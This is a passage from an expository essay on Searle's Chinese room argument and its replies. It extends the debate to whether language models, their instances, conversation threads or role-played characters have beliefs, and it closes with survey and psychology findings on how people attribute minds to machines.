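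Kaernbach looked for understanding that the participants could not report by comparing their reaction times with those of a control group who knew the meaning. If some hidden part of the uninformed participants was doing arithmetic, the same problems might slow both groups. The two patterns were highly correlated, but Kaernbach traced the correlation to memory load and response priming, in which one response makes another easier. Neither requires knowledge of numbers, and he found no trace of tacit understanding.

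The result is evidence that people don't unconsciously pick up the meaning of symbols by learning rules for them, but it is weak evidence against virtual minds. A few rules for combining letters are much simpler than a program that can hold a conversation, and Cole could consistently say that they are far too simple to create a mind. Even if they did create one separate from the participant, reaction times might not reveal it.

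### What in a language model could have beliefs

Language models have made something like Cole's bilingual program common. The same trained network can talk to one person in Chinese as a patient tutor and to another in Korean as a pirate, and neither conversation has to affect the other. It is not obvious what, if anything, has beliefs in this case.

Chalmers took up this problem in a 2025 paper and summarised his position in the abstract for a Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists the four candidates that Chalmers considers. The table adds a fifth, the character that the model portrays.

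| Candidate | What it is | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network and its weights, the numbers that training fixed | It is the same in conversations that express opposite beliefs |
| Hardware instance | The chips running the model | The chips may change in the middle of a conversation |
| Virtual instance | A running copy of the model, whichever chips carry it out | One copy may serve unrelated conversations |
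| Thread | A continuing conversation and the record that links its turns | It may contain several speakers |
| Character | The tutor or pirate whom the text portrays | It may be no more than a fiction |

The same weights can produce an atheist in one conversation and a devout Catholic in another. That is one reason to doubt that the weights hold beliefs, though they may seem the natural place to look for stable general knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Another is that the weights do nothing until a computer runs them. Simon, commenting on pauldfr's Substack, thinks it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs that belongs to the whole model, and would assign beliefs to individual agents, roughly one for each conversation.

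The hardware is a poor candidate for a different reason. A data centre can send successive messages from one user to different machines, and each machine can serve many users. If the user were talking to the hardware, she might begin a conversation with one machine and finish it with another without noticing.

Chalmers argues that people talk to virtual entities, each tied together by a memory thread based on a conversation. A basic chatbot "remembers" what the user said because the system resends the earlier messages to the model each time she writes. A second conversation has a separate record of messages and so, on this view, a separate interlocutor. Chalmers compares this with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers undergo a procedure that separates their memories of work from their memories of home.

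A thing spread over many machines can still be real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* retells Chalmers's argument about the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world maintain the cart, but a shopper can put a book in it and rely on finding the book there later. The cart is a real virtual object, unlike the fictional Frodo. This comparison does not show that a virtual interlocutor has a mind, because philosophers disagree about what a virtual believer would have to do, while everyone agrees on what it takes for a virtual cart to keep track of goods, which is all it has to do.

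Murray Shanahan is more cautious about such talk. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns that the better these models mimic human language, the more readily people see them as human-like, and that words such as "knows" and "believes" strengthen this tendency. In later work, Shanahan discusses artificial agents that role-play human-like behaviour. If a chatbot is playing a part, its user should not attribute the character's beliefs to the model, just as a theatre audience does not attribute Hamlet's beliefs to the actor.

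In one of Shanahan's examples, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it by asking questions. The chatbot finally names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The character talked as if it had one object in mind, but the system had not settled on one, unless it had recorded its choice in notes the user could not see. A human actor playing this game on stage could really have thought of an object. With a language model, it is an open question whether anyone with thoughts of their own is behind the character.

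Some philosophers would attribute beliefs to the character itself, because they hold that having beliefs is largely a matter of behaving in ways that other people can make sense of by attributing beliefs. On this view, a character that stays coherent for a whole conversation could have beliefs even if several machines took turns producing it, though the guessing game suggests that the character may not be fully coherent. Shanahan does not think the strangeness of such entities is a reason to ignore them. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), which is about consciousness more than belief, he points out that Thomas Aquinas studied angels in philosophical detail.

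Chalmers asks what people are talking to when they talk to language models, without first deciding whether the models have minds. He says that they have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. The term leaves open whether the system also has a real belief. In the abstract for a May 2026 lecture, which Bay Area Science listed under the paper's title, Chalmers calls the systems "at least quasi-agents".

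Congdon objects that this makes quasi-desires too easy to have. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, kept conversations going largely by turning people's remarks into questions, so one could say it quasi-desired to know more about them. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in kind, not just in degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. Chalmers could grant ELIZA a few quasi-desires without harming his account, because he designed the term to set that question aside. Searle could accept the term for the same reason. By this standard, the Chinese room quasi-believes that the man in the story did not eat his burned hamburger, but Searle would still say that nothing in the room believes anything about him.

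## Whether a body or a simulated brain would change the verdict

Other critics agree with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but they attribute this to the kind of machine he chose. The room has no senses and can't act on anything, and its program works nothing like a brain. They think a computer with a body, or one that copied a brain closely enough, might understand Chinese.

### The robot reply

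Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, made or eaten one, or have talked to people who have. The man in the room can't connect the Chinese word for it with any such experience. Supporters of the robot reply would therefore put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, and with arms and legs that the program controls. The robot could walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Boden, Dennett, Fodor and Harnad among those who have supported some version of this reply.

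Searle first points out that the robot reply gives up strong AI, since its supporters now say that understanding requires causal relations with the outside world as well as a program. Then he puts the man inside the robot and gives him more Chinese symbols and more rules in English. Some of the symbols come from the robot's camera, and some of those the man hands back drive the motors in its limbs. The man doesn't know this, and he sees no picture from the camera. Searle concludes that the man still understands no Chinese and that the robot, which moves as its wiring and program make it, has no intentional states either.

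The conclusion about the man is hard to dispute. Tim Crane argued in 1991 that if the man memorised the rules and then started acting in the world of Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. That is plausible, but he would be learning from his own eyes and ears, and the man in the robot never gets to use his.

The conclusion about the robot depends on the same inference from part to whole that Copeland objected to. Asked in Chinese what it saw, the robot might answer that it saw an old friend, while the man, asked in English, would complain about the same four walls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his rules, unaware of the damage and not guilty of it. These examples make it odd to treat the man's ignorance as the robot's, but they don't show that the robot sees or intends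 anything, since a runaway lorry can also wreck a street without intending to.

Fodor thought Searle had tested the wrong connection. In his commentary, *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980), he granted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he held that a computer might have beliefs if it had the right causal connections to the world, and a connection through a man in the robot's head isn't one of them. Suppose a woman at a window taps a coded description of the street onto the arm of a blindfolded friend who doesn't know the code. The street causes the taps, but the friend doesn't see the street by feeling them. This doesn't show that people can't see the street by looking through the window. Fodor accused Searle of making a similar mistake by inferring that every causal link would fail because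 one did.

Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones, and he spent much of the next two decades trying to identify them. Searle can therefore question whether the man makes any difference, since the circuits that do his job in an ordinary robot also respond only to the form of the symbols.

In 1991 Fodor gave a stricter answer, that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with nobody in between. By this definition, the man isn't running the program. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms he had received and said that Fodor offered no argument for it. The definition also implies that the clerks who carried out Turing's wartime programs weren't running them. Fodor's 1980 objection is better because it doesn't depend on this definition.

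### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990) thinks the phrase "the right connections" hides most of the difficulty. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* asks how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who read its output. Harnad imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry she looks up leads only to more characters she doesn't understand. If she already spoke another language, she might eventually succeed, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, by using her knowledge of the world to guess what the entries were about. Harnad thinks she could never succeed if Chinese had to be her first language, and he adds in a note that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help her.

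A camera alone doesn't solve the problem, because its image of a horse doesn't mean the horse. Harnad proposes to build meaning up from the senses in stages. The system first stores copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, so that it can judge how alike two horses look. These copies blend into one another too much to separate horses from donkeys, so the system also has to learn which features reliably distinguish a horse. A neural network could learn these features from examples, with correction when it gets a name wrong. "Horse" then names whatever has those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both connected to the senses in this way, the system can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" alone, and could in principle recognise the first zebra it meets.

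Harnad suggests two tests of whether a system's symbols are grounded. The symbols must combine by rules into larger expressions with systematic meanings, as words do in sentences. The system must also be able to tell apart, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to. He admits that a machine could pass both tests without having subjective meaning, and in 2012 he argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

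Sensors also give Harnad a way to answer Searle's man in the robot. The man can do everything the program does, but he can't turn light into electrical signals as the camera does. That conversion is not computation, so he is no longer doing everything the system does.

In *Intentionality and Computationalism*, Dyer doubts that real sensors matter so much. A programmer could simulate a room with a chair in it, work out what signals a robot's camera would send there, and feed them to the robot's program. As the program moved its simulated body, the signals would change to match. Dyer thinks a system's word "chair" can have meaning if the system has internal representations that let it behave as if it remembered seeing a chair.

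That might be enough for convincing behaviour, but it is less clear that the word would refer to chairs if no chair had ever affected the system. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain kept in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences, couldn't wonder whether it was in a vat, because its word "vat" would not refer to vats.

### Models that take in pictures and move robots

Dyer also thinks that a typed conversation can test for grounding. He would ask the machine to put its right hand behind its neck, reach round towards the left side of its face, and report how much of the face it could touch. A language model trained only on text can answer such a question sensibly, even though it has no body. Either text contains more information about bodies than Harnad expected, or a good answer is weaker evidence of grounding than Dyer thought.

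Many current models process images as well as text. Software divides a picture into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and gives these lists to the same network that processes the words. Some models also control robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, uses camera images and instructions in ordinary language to move a robot's arms.

Harnad's dictionary is a poor comparison for these systems. Every entry in it leads only to more words, whereas a network of this kind learns to associate "horse" with patterns in pictures of horses, much as he suggested a network might. With stored pictures, the association still depends on the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions. A robot with its own camera depends less on people. If it reaches for a cup and its gripper closes on nothing, the attempt fails because of where the cup is, although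 a person probably gave the robot the task.

None of this affects Searle's answer. The picture reaches the network as numbers, and the man could multiply and add them without learning that they came from a camera. A person's view of these machines therefore depends on her view of Fodor's objection. If causal links can supply content, a robot that handles cups is a much better candidate for intentionality than Schank's program, which had only typed stories about lobster, but if sensors supply only more symbols, the robot is no better. Even by Harnad's standard, these robots fall far short, because their language models can talk about far more things than the robots can find or pick up.

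### Simulating a brain

Supporters of the brain simulator reply would replace story programs with a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If the computer goes through the same steps as her brain, they ask, how can she understand the story when the computer doesn't?

Searle finds this an odd proposal from supporters of strong AI, who had said that people could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. In reply, he imagines the man operating a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and the Chinese answers come out at the other end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle says that the pipes certainly don't. He also denies that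 the man and the pipes understand it together, because the man could memorise the layout and do the plumbing in his imagination without understanding Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is no longer the same argument. In the original room, the evidence was the man's failure to understand. Here he only helps carry out the process, and the claim that the pipes don't understand rests on a feeling that plumbing is the wrong kind of thing to understand anything, as in Leibniz's mill. The same feeling would count against brains. Ray Kurzweil argued in 2002 that a brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. David Cole imagined in 1984 that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. They would find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could produce someone who understood English.

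The man turns his valves one at a time, whereas neurons work simultaneously. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese but blamed its method. They held that the brain transforms whole patterns of activity, as a neural network does, rather than applying rules to sentence-like symbols. Searle imagined a Chinese gym to counter this kind of view, with people who speak only English acting as the network's units. Nobody in the gym understands Chinese, but the Churchlands said that no single neuron understands English either, though a whole brain does. Andy Clark agreed with them that Searle was right about Schank's program but wrong about networks. He thought functionalists should look for the important causal roles at the level of a network's individual units.

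Dyer imagines a similar crowd doing arithmetic on a football field. Each person raises or lowers a hand according to what the people nearby do, and together they add two binary numbers without any of them knowing it. Dyer says the crowd really does add. Searle could reply that, as with the triangles and squares, it adds only if somebody interprets a raised hand as 1 and a lowered hand as 0. He thinks a Chinese speaker's understanding doesn't depend on how anyone interprets her neurons.

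Searle also has a general objection to treating simulations as the real thing. A computer simulation of a five-alarm fire won't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulated rainstorm won't leave anyone drenched. He thinks a simulated brain likewise lacks the power to produce intentional states. Dyer agrees about storms, because a storm requires moving air. But if thinking consists in processing information, he says, then a computer that simulates the processing is actually doing it.

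Searle replies that "processing information" has two senses. In the first, people who do a sum think about numbers, whereas a computer that prints "4" when asked for 2 plus 2 doesn't know that "4" means four. In the second, looser sense, both computers and rainstorms process information.

### The combination reply

The combination reply puts all of this into one robot. A brain-shaped computer in its skull simulates every synapse of a human brain, and nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's. Searle admits that people would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to this robot, as long as they knew nothing more about it. He adds that the simulated synapses would play no part in this, because if the robot looked and behaved enough like a person, people would assume that it had mental states and some inner mechanism that could produce them.

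But if they then discovered a man inside, matching meaningless symbols according to a rule book, Searle thinks they would drop the assumption and regard the robot as an "ingenious mechanical dummy". He thinks they would do the same if they found a computer running a program. Dogs and apes are different, he says. We can't make sense of their behavior without attributing intentional states to them, and we can see that they have eyes, noses and skin like ours, so it is reasonable to assume that similar causes are at work inside them.

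People might not change their minds so readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what would happen if the android turned out to be one's spouse, and mentions a television episode in which a man falls in love with a companion he knows from the start is an android. These examples are better evidence about human attachment than about whether androids have mental states.

A better reason to doubt Searle's answer is that finding out how something works undermines a belief about its mind only if the new explanation replaces the old one. A child who spots the puppeteer's strings stops thinking that the puppet is angry, but someone who learns how neurons make her neighbour shout still thinks that he is angry. Searle needs the program to replace beliefs as the explanation of the robot's behaviour, as the strings replace the puppet's anger. He can't show this just by explaining the robot's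 behaviour without reference to beliefs, because a complete neuroscience might make that possible for the neighbour too. He has to rely on a difference between what brains can cause and what programs can cause.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Zenon Pylyshyn, who also wrote a commentary on Searle's paper, tested this difference by imagining surgeons gradually replacing the cells in a person's brain with chips, each programmed to respond to inputs exactly as the original cell did. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals, so the patient would keep talking as before. Pylyshyn said that on Searle's view the patient would eventually stop meaning anything by what he said, a consequence Pylyshyn thought astonishing. What other people took to be words would become, for the patient, just noises that the circuits caused him to make.

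The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the operation with the Chinese room. Searle sits in the room and controls a patient's first artificial neuron by radio. When a light shows that neighbouring neurons have stimulated it, he works some switches according to a program, and the device releases the same chemicals the natural neuron would have. As the patient's disease progresses, Searle takes over more and more neurons. If he could work fast enough, nobody else would notice a difference. The question is whether the patient would notice, and if so, when.

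It would be very strange if the patient understood the word "hamburger" perfectly well until the surgeons replaced one particular cell. But he could still lose his understanding gradually, just as a man can go bald even though losing no single hair makes him bald. Searle allows that understanding comes in degrees, so he could say that the patient's English gradually becomes like Searle's German and then like his Chinese.

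It is harder to say what the patient would think during the operation. David Chalmers, whose 1996 version concerns conscious experience, argued that if the patient's experience faded, he would still believe it was as vivid as ever. Chalmers found it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience, and concluded that it would not fade. The argument works less well for meaning, because the patient's belief that he still means what he says is itself an intentional state. If all his beliefs lost their content, he would have no beliefs left, including false ones about his own mind.

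In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined doctors replacing a failing brain with silicon chips. He described three possible outcomes. The patient's mental life might continue unchanged. It might shrink while his behaviour stayed the same, so that he went blind and was horrified to hear his own voice report that he saw something red. Or his mind might survive while his body became paralysed. Searle thought that argument alone could not settle which of these would happen. He doesn't claim that chips must destroy meaning, so he doesn't have to name a step at which it disappears.

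But the last two outcomes fit Pylyshyn's case badly. He stipulated that the patient's behaviour stays the same, which rules out paralysis. And if every remaining neuron keeps receiving its usual signals, it is hard to see what change in the brain could produce the patient's horror.

Even if the patient's understanding survived, that would not establish strong AI, because a chip in a brain does more than follow a program. It also has to affect living cells at the right moments. Its success would show that understanding can survive a change of material, which Searle does not rule out. To establish strong AI, the argument would also have to show that a single computer simulating all the chips would understand.

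Dyer tries to close this gap with a story in which scientists discover that a tiny creature controls everyone's neurons by following a big book of instructions, with no idea what it is doing. People who read about this in *Science* would decide that the creature's ignorance didn't matter, rather than that they had never understood English. Searle could accept this and still point out that the neurons in the story are alive, and that their chemistry might contribute something that isn't in the book.

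### The brain's causal powers

That contribution is what Searle means by the brain's causal powers. His view, which he called biological naturalism, holds that brain processes cause mental states and that these states are biological features of the brain, much as digestion is of the stomach. A program, Searle argues, has no causal power of its own except to produce the next formal step when a machine runs it. The machine has other effects, such as giving off heat, but another machine could run the same program without them. In 2010 he wrote that describing a system in terms of its program leaves out the brain's "biologically specific powers".

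Dyer accepts that intelligence requires both patterns and a physical structure that can cause new ones. If someone filmed every pattern that an AI system produced and played back the tape, nobody would call the tape intelligent, because it can't respond to anything new. But he argues that loading a program gives a computer such a structure, since two identical machines with different programs differ physically in their memories. He compares this with a Gothic church, whose style depends on how the bricks are arranged, not on whether they are clay or cement. Dyer and Searle agree that causes matter but disagree about whether the right arrangement is enough.

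Critics complain that Searle never says which powers he means. Pylyshyn challenged him to say whether they arise at the level of groups of cells, single neurons, molecules or atoms, and said that people could simulate any of these with the wrong kind of stuff. He also rejected Searle's comparison with lactation. Milk has a chemical definition, but nobody expects to find a belief by running a chemical test on brain tissue. The man in the room also has a human brain and still doesn't understand Chinese, so the right material can't be enough.

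Searle can answer some of this. People can know that brains produce understanding without knowing how, just as farmers knew that crops needed sunlight long before anyone knew about chlorophyll. He also doesn't claim that brain tissue is enough regardless of what it is doing. But his ignorance of the relevant powers limits what he can rule out. Searle says that stones, toilet paper and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff" to have intentionality, yet he leaves the question open for Martians and for silicon. Without an account of the powers, he can't explain why these cases differ or tell whether a silicon brain has them.

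The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. He thinks what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is made of, because neurons have to keep themselves alive as well as send signals. This gives a reason to doubt that a program could capture everything that matters for consciousness.

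However, Seth's argument is about consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence. It counts against intentionality in computers only if intentionality requires consciousness. Searle came to believe something close to this, and Terry Horgan argued in 2013 that genuine original intentionality requires conscious states. A philosopher who denies that intentionality requires consciousness could accept Seth's whole argument and still think a computer might have beliefs.

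Dyer had already considered the suggestion that a mind needs a living body. Even if a neuron's firing depends on its metabolism, he says, a program could represent the shape and chemistry of all the molecules involved and simulate how they interact. The computation would be enormous but finite. He also doubts that life is any easier to define than intentionality, since even a metal robot takes in energy and gives off heat. A defender of the biological view can reply, as Searle did about a simulated rainstorm, that a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

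A robot might instead have a real body to look after. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom Ziemke argued in 2016 that a robot with several layers of bodily regulation might ground emotion and meaning. Running out of power would then matter to the robot, as John's lobster never mattered to SAM. But if a computer program did the regulating, Searle could repeat his objection by imagining the man inside the robot, following rules that keep its batteries charged without understanding what they do.

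## How far intuitions about the room can be trusted

Much of the dispute so far has depended on what people find plausible. Searle, for example, judged that a man and some bits of paper could not together understand Chinese. Philosophers call such judgements intuitions. They seem right to the person who makes them without being inferred from anything else.

### What a thought experiment can establish

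Some thought experiments hardly need intuitions. Galileo asked what would happen if heavy bodies fell faster than light ones and someone tied a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster, which is a contradiction.

Searle's description of the man at work in the Chinese room counts against strong AI only if readers are right that nothing in the room comes to understand Chinese. The description reveals no contradiction in strong AI itself, so it matters how good readers are at judging such a case.

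In 2001, Damper doubted that anyone could learn much from the Chinese room. He wrote that a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker was so far beyond the technology of the time that it amounted to science fiction. Chatbots now converse fluently in Chinese, but the idea of a man running such a program by hand is still as fanciful as it was then.

### A feeling or a plain fact

Ned Block said in his 1980 commentary on Searle's paper that the argument gets its force from the intuition that certain things do not think, and that good evidence can override an intuition. Margaret Boden added in 1988 that untutored ideas about how mind depends on matter are especially poor evidence, because science may change them. Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a term he came up with while discussing it with Douglas Hofstadter. An intuition pump is a story that leads its audience to a conclusion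 by directing their attention to some details and away from others. Paul Thagard proposed in 2013 that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. Cole's conscious neurons, which can't believe that they jointly understand English, are a plausible opposite to Searle's room.

Searle replied to his commentators that his argument did not rest on intuition in this dismissive sense. He regards it as a plain fact that he does not understand Chinese, and he holds that following the rules in the room wouldn't change that.

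In 2002, Larry Hauser questioned whether Searle, imagining himself in the room, could be sure that he understood no Chinese. He accused Searle of moving from "it seems to me quite obvious that I understand nothing" to the conclusion that he really understands nothing. Descartes similarly inferred from being able to imagine himself without a body that he could exist without one. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but the man in the room might be an exception who understands Chinese without being aware of it.

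The man might understand Chinese unconsciously, but there is more evidence about him than his own report. If someone slid a note under the door saying in Chinese that the building was on fire, he would look up the symbols, hand back a suitable reply, and stay in his chair instead of escaping. If he understood Chinese unconsciously, that should sometimes affect what he does for his own reasons, and it never would. Searle can therefore reasonably treat it as a plain fact that the man doesn't understand Chinese.

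That the man doesn't understand Chinese is a fact about him, and Block was objecting to intuitions about other things. The man can't report whether he and the paper jointly understand Chinese. Searle gives two reasons for thinking they don't. First, he has the man memorise the rules, and makes the disputed inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him does. Second, he says the alternative is implausible. Only the second reason appeals to intuition, and it carries little weight with anyone who doesn't share that intuition.

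### Changing the concept

Block also suggested that people might have to adjust their concept of understanding if certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as human beings. Other concepts have changed in this way. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists did not correct them by asking what "fish" ordinarily meant. Jerome Wakefield, who developed the idea in 2003, says that a computational account of meaning is a scientific theory and should be judged by what it explains. However, he thinks such accounts fail anyway, because they leave it indeterminate what a state means.

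In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Steven Pinker argues that Searle has only drawn attention to how English speakers use the word "understand". They hesitate to apply it to cases that look too unlike the familiar ones, but in Pinker's view nothing scientific depends on that habit. He also cites a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans can think, because human heads are full of meat.

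Schank's remarks about SAM, the program that answered questions about John's lobster, give Pinker some support. In 1978, Schank explained that by "understand" he meant building a linked causal chain to represent what took place in a story. SAM could do that, so Searle had no reason to deny that it understood in this sense. By 2015, Schank was using the word more strictly and held that no computer could understand what someone told it.

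But the disagreement is about more than a word. Even if everyone used "understand" as Schank did in 1978, they could still ask whether anything in SAM was about lobster, or whether only its programmers and readers had lobster in mind. The reclassification of whales as mammals is a better precedent than Schank's definition, because biologists discovered something that whales share with other mammals. A comparable discovery about understanding would require a theory of what human understanding consists in, and philosophers do not agree on one.

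The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt tried in 2002 to separate the question from intuition. They conceded that Searle had refuted the claim that any program able to pass the Turing test must understand. But they thought he had not refuted the claim that a program could meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, and they argued that three existing programs did. They said that testing such a claim requires a definition of "understand". A definition makes the question easier to test, but the result depends on which definition is used, and Searle would reject any that a system could satisfy without intentionality.

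### The luminous room

In their 1990 reply to Searle in *Scientific American*, Paul and Patricia Churchland tried to show by example how such intuitions go wrong. They imagined a critic testing James Clerk Maxwell's 1860s proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic stands in a dark room and waves a magnet, which according to Maxwell produces electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so the critic concludes that electromagnetic waves can't be enough for light.

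The Churchlands imagine a critic who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they are extremely weak, and if he waves it twice a second they repeat only twice a second, while the waves of visible light repeat about 500 trillion times a second. The Churchlands think Searle's readers are equally poorly placed to tell whether manipulating symbols could amount to understanding.

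Searle answered that electromagnetic waves have causal powers that he says formal symbols lack. This answer relies on his view that a program can't produce meaning, which the Churchlands wanted him to stop taking for granted. Dennett pointed out that a running program also consists of physical events.

A better reason to doubt the analogy is that supporters of strong AI have no evidence comparable to what physicists had for Maxwell's theory, which predicted a speed for electromagnetic waves that matched the measured speed of light. The luminous room shows that understanding could be present without anyone noticing it, but gives no reason to think that it is.

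The critic looks for light and sees none, while Searle's man reports on his own understanding, which people are usually good at. The example therefore does little to undermine his report. It is more effective against confident claims about the room as a whole, since neither the man nor anyone outside can directly observe whether the room understands.

### Fast and slow copies of one program

Pinker thinks the luminous room is about speed. In his view, Searle slows a mental process until people no longer think of it as understanding, just as the critic slows the waves until people no longer see them as light. Dennett (1987) had already argued in *Fast Thinking* that speed matters to having a mind.

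Dennett imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them about a million times slower than the other. The slow one could be made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, so in one sense they can do the same things. But only the fast one can react to cars and predators quickly enough to steer a body through the real world. Dennett says people could for this reason call the fast machine "literally a mind" and deny that the slow one is. He doesn't think anything mysterious happens above a certain speed. In a world where everything that mattered took place a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

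Dennett uses this to offer a different account of the brain's causal powers. Terrence Sejnowski had estimated that the brain carries out about a thousand trillion operations a second. If the molecules inside each neuron also help to process information, silicon chips might never keep up. Dennett admits that this is speculative, and the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that a neuron had no way to exploit the speed of its molecules. But if it were true, brain chemistry would be essential because a machine without it would be too slow, which anyone could check. Dennett was willing to bet that anything as nimble in the world as C3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain controlling it. Chips now hold conversations at human speed, which counts against the bet for talking, but the bet also covered physical movement.

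The powers that interest Searle need not affect behaviour. Dennett quotes him as saying that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant" and that a robot which managed perfectly well in the world might be "a total zombie", with no mental life at all. Dennett concludes that Searle's real subject is consciousness. On this view, people find the room persuasive because they imagine being the man and find no experience of understanding Chinese, and they never consider whether there could be meaning without that experience.

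Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett about speed in 1989, arguing that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking or being conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster would not lead people to conclude that humans had never understood their own languages.

Maudlin has the stronger case about intentionality. A thought about a hamburger that took a century to complete would be no use to a hungry person, but it would still be about a hamburger. Dennett's slow world supports the same conclusion, since a questioner who is content to wait has already slowed down the part of the world that matters to the room. And if the man's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, even in timing, he is fast enough to meet Dennett's standard.

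### Four centuries for a piece of text

The man's slowness does affect how well anyone can imagine the case. A small language model might have 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce one more piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 14 billion operations. A man who did one operation every second, without sleeping, would need about 440 years.

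That is the time the man would need for a single piece. If a story and a question about it came to a hundred pieces, he would need about 44,000 years to process them all before he could produce the first piece of an answer. A computer that runs the same model at fifty pieces a second is about 700 billion times faster than he is, a far larger difference than between Dennett's two machines. Just reading the model's 7 billion numbers once, at one a second, would take him more than 200 years, so he could not memorise them, as Searle imagines him doing. Many current models are much larger.

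These figures don't refute Searle's argument, which requires only that a man could follow the program, and a man who lived long enough could. They also don't show that the system understands anything, because a calculation can be enormously long and still be about nothing. Searle can also say that if the man learned no Chinese from the first multiplication, there is no reason to expect him to learn any from the next billion.

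That is a good argument about the man, but the figures undermine any confidence gained from picturing the room. A reader who imagines someone leafing through a rule book and copying out a symbol is picturing perhaps a few dozen steps. Nobody has observed a process of 14 billion steps from the inside, or has any practice in judging what one could produce. Intuitions about the whole room, including the intuition that it would understand, are therefore guesses about a case nobody can picture.

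### What philosophers think

If one person's intuition is weak evidence, asking many people might help. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey they ran between 15 October and 16 November 2020. They invited 7,685 academic philosophers from around the world, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. One of the hundred questions was "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*).

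About 1,030 people answered the survey question about the Chinese room: 67.1% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 17.8% chose "understands", and 14.9% gave some other answer. Volunteers with strong opinions made almost no difference to the result, even though the survey assigned the question to only a sixth of the participants and let the rest choose whether to answer it. Counting those who skipped the question, "doesn't understand" got 60.1% among the philosophers assigned it and 60.0% overall.

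A clear majority sides with Searle, but it is less clear what they agree with. The question doesn't specify whether it is about the man, the whole room or a virtual mind. Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that the survey's options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. The Churchlands would presumably have voted with Searle, though they thought a different kind of machine might understand Chinese.

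Other answers in the survey suggest that many philosophers are open to machine minds, though these questions were about consciousness rather than belief. 3.4% accepted that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82.4% rejected it. But 39.2% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 26.8% rejected that.

The survey also bears on Dennett's suspicion that people judge the room by thinking about consciousness. Only 12.6% of respondents chose conscious experience as the basis of intentionality, whereas 34.7% chose causal connections or biological purposes. So most people who say the room doesn't understand can't be relying on a theory that intentionality comes from consciousness, though imagining what it is like to be the man might still influence them. Bourget and Chalmers also checked whether being asked which things are conscious changed people's answers about the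 room, or the other way round, and found no significant effect.

The philosophers answered two years before the release of ChatGPT, so some may have changed their minds. Bourget and Chalmers do not treat their results as a guide to the truth, because it is not clear that philosophers' views tend to converge on it. Relying on specialists doesn't remove the problem. In the same survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the subject may have persuaded them, or believers may be more likely to take it up.

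### Robots, triangles and chatbots

Psychologists have studied how readily people without philosophical training describe machines in mental terms. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short picture stories in which iCub, a humanoid robot, grasped, pointed at or looked at things, sometimes with people present. Each story came with two explanations of what the robot had done, one mechanical, such as a fault or a calibration, and one mental, such as curiosity or a desire. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible. Overall they leaned somewhat towards the mechanical explanations, but they favoured a substantial number of the mental ones.

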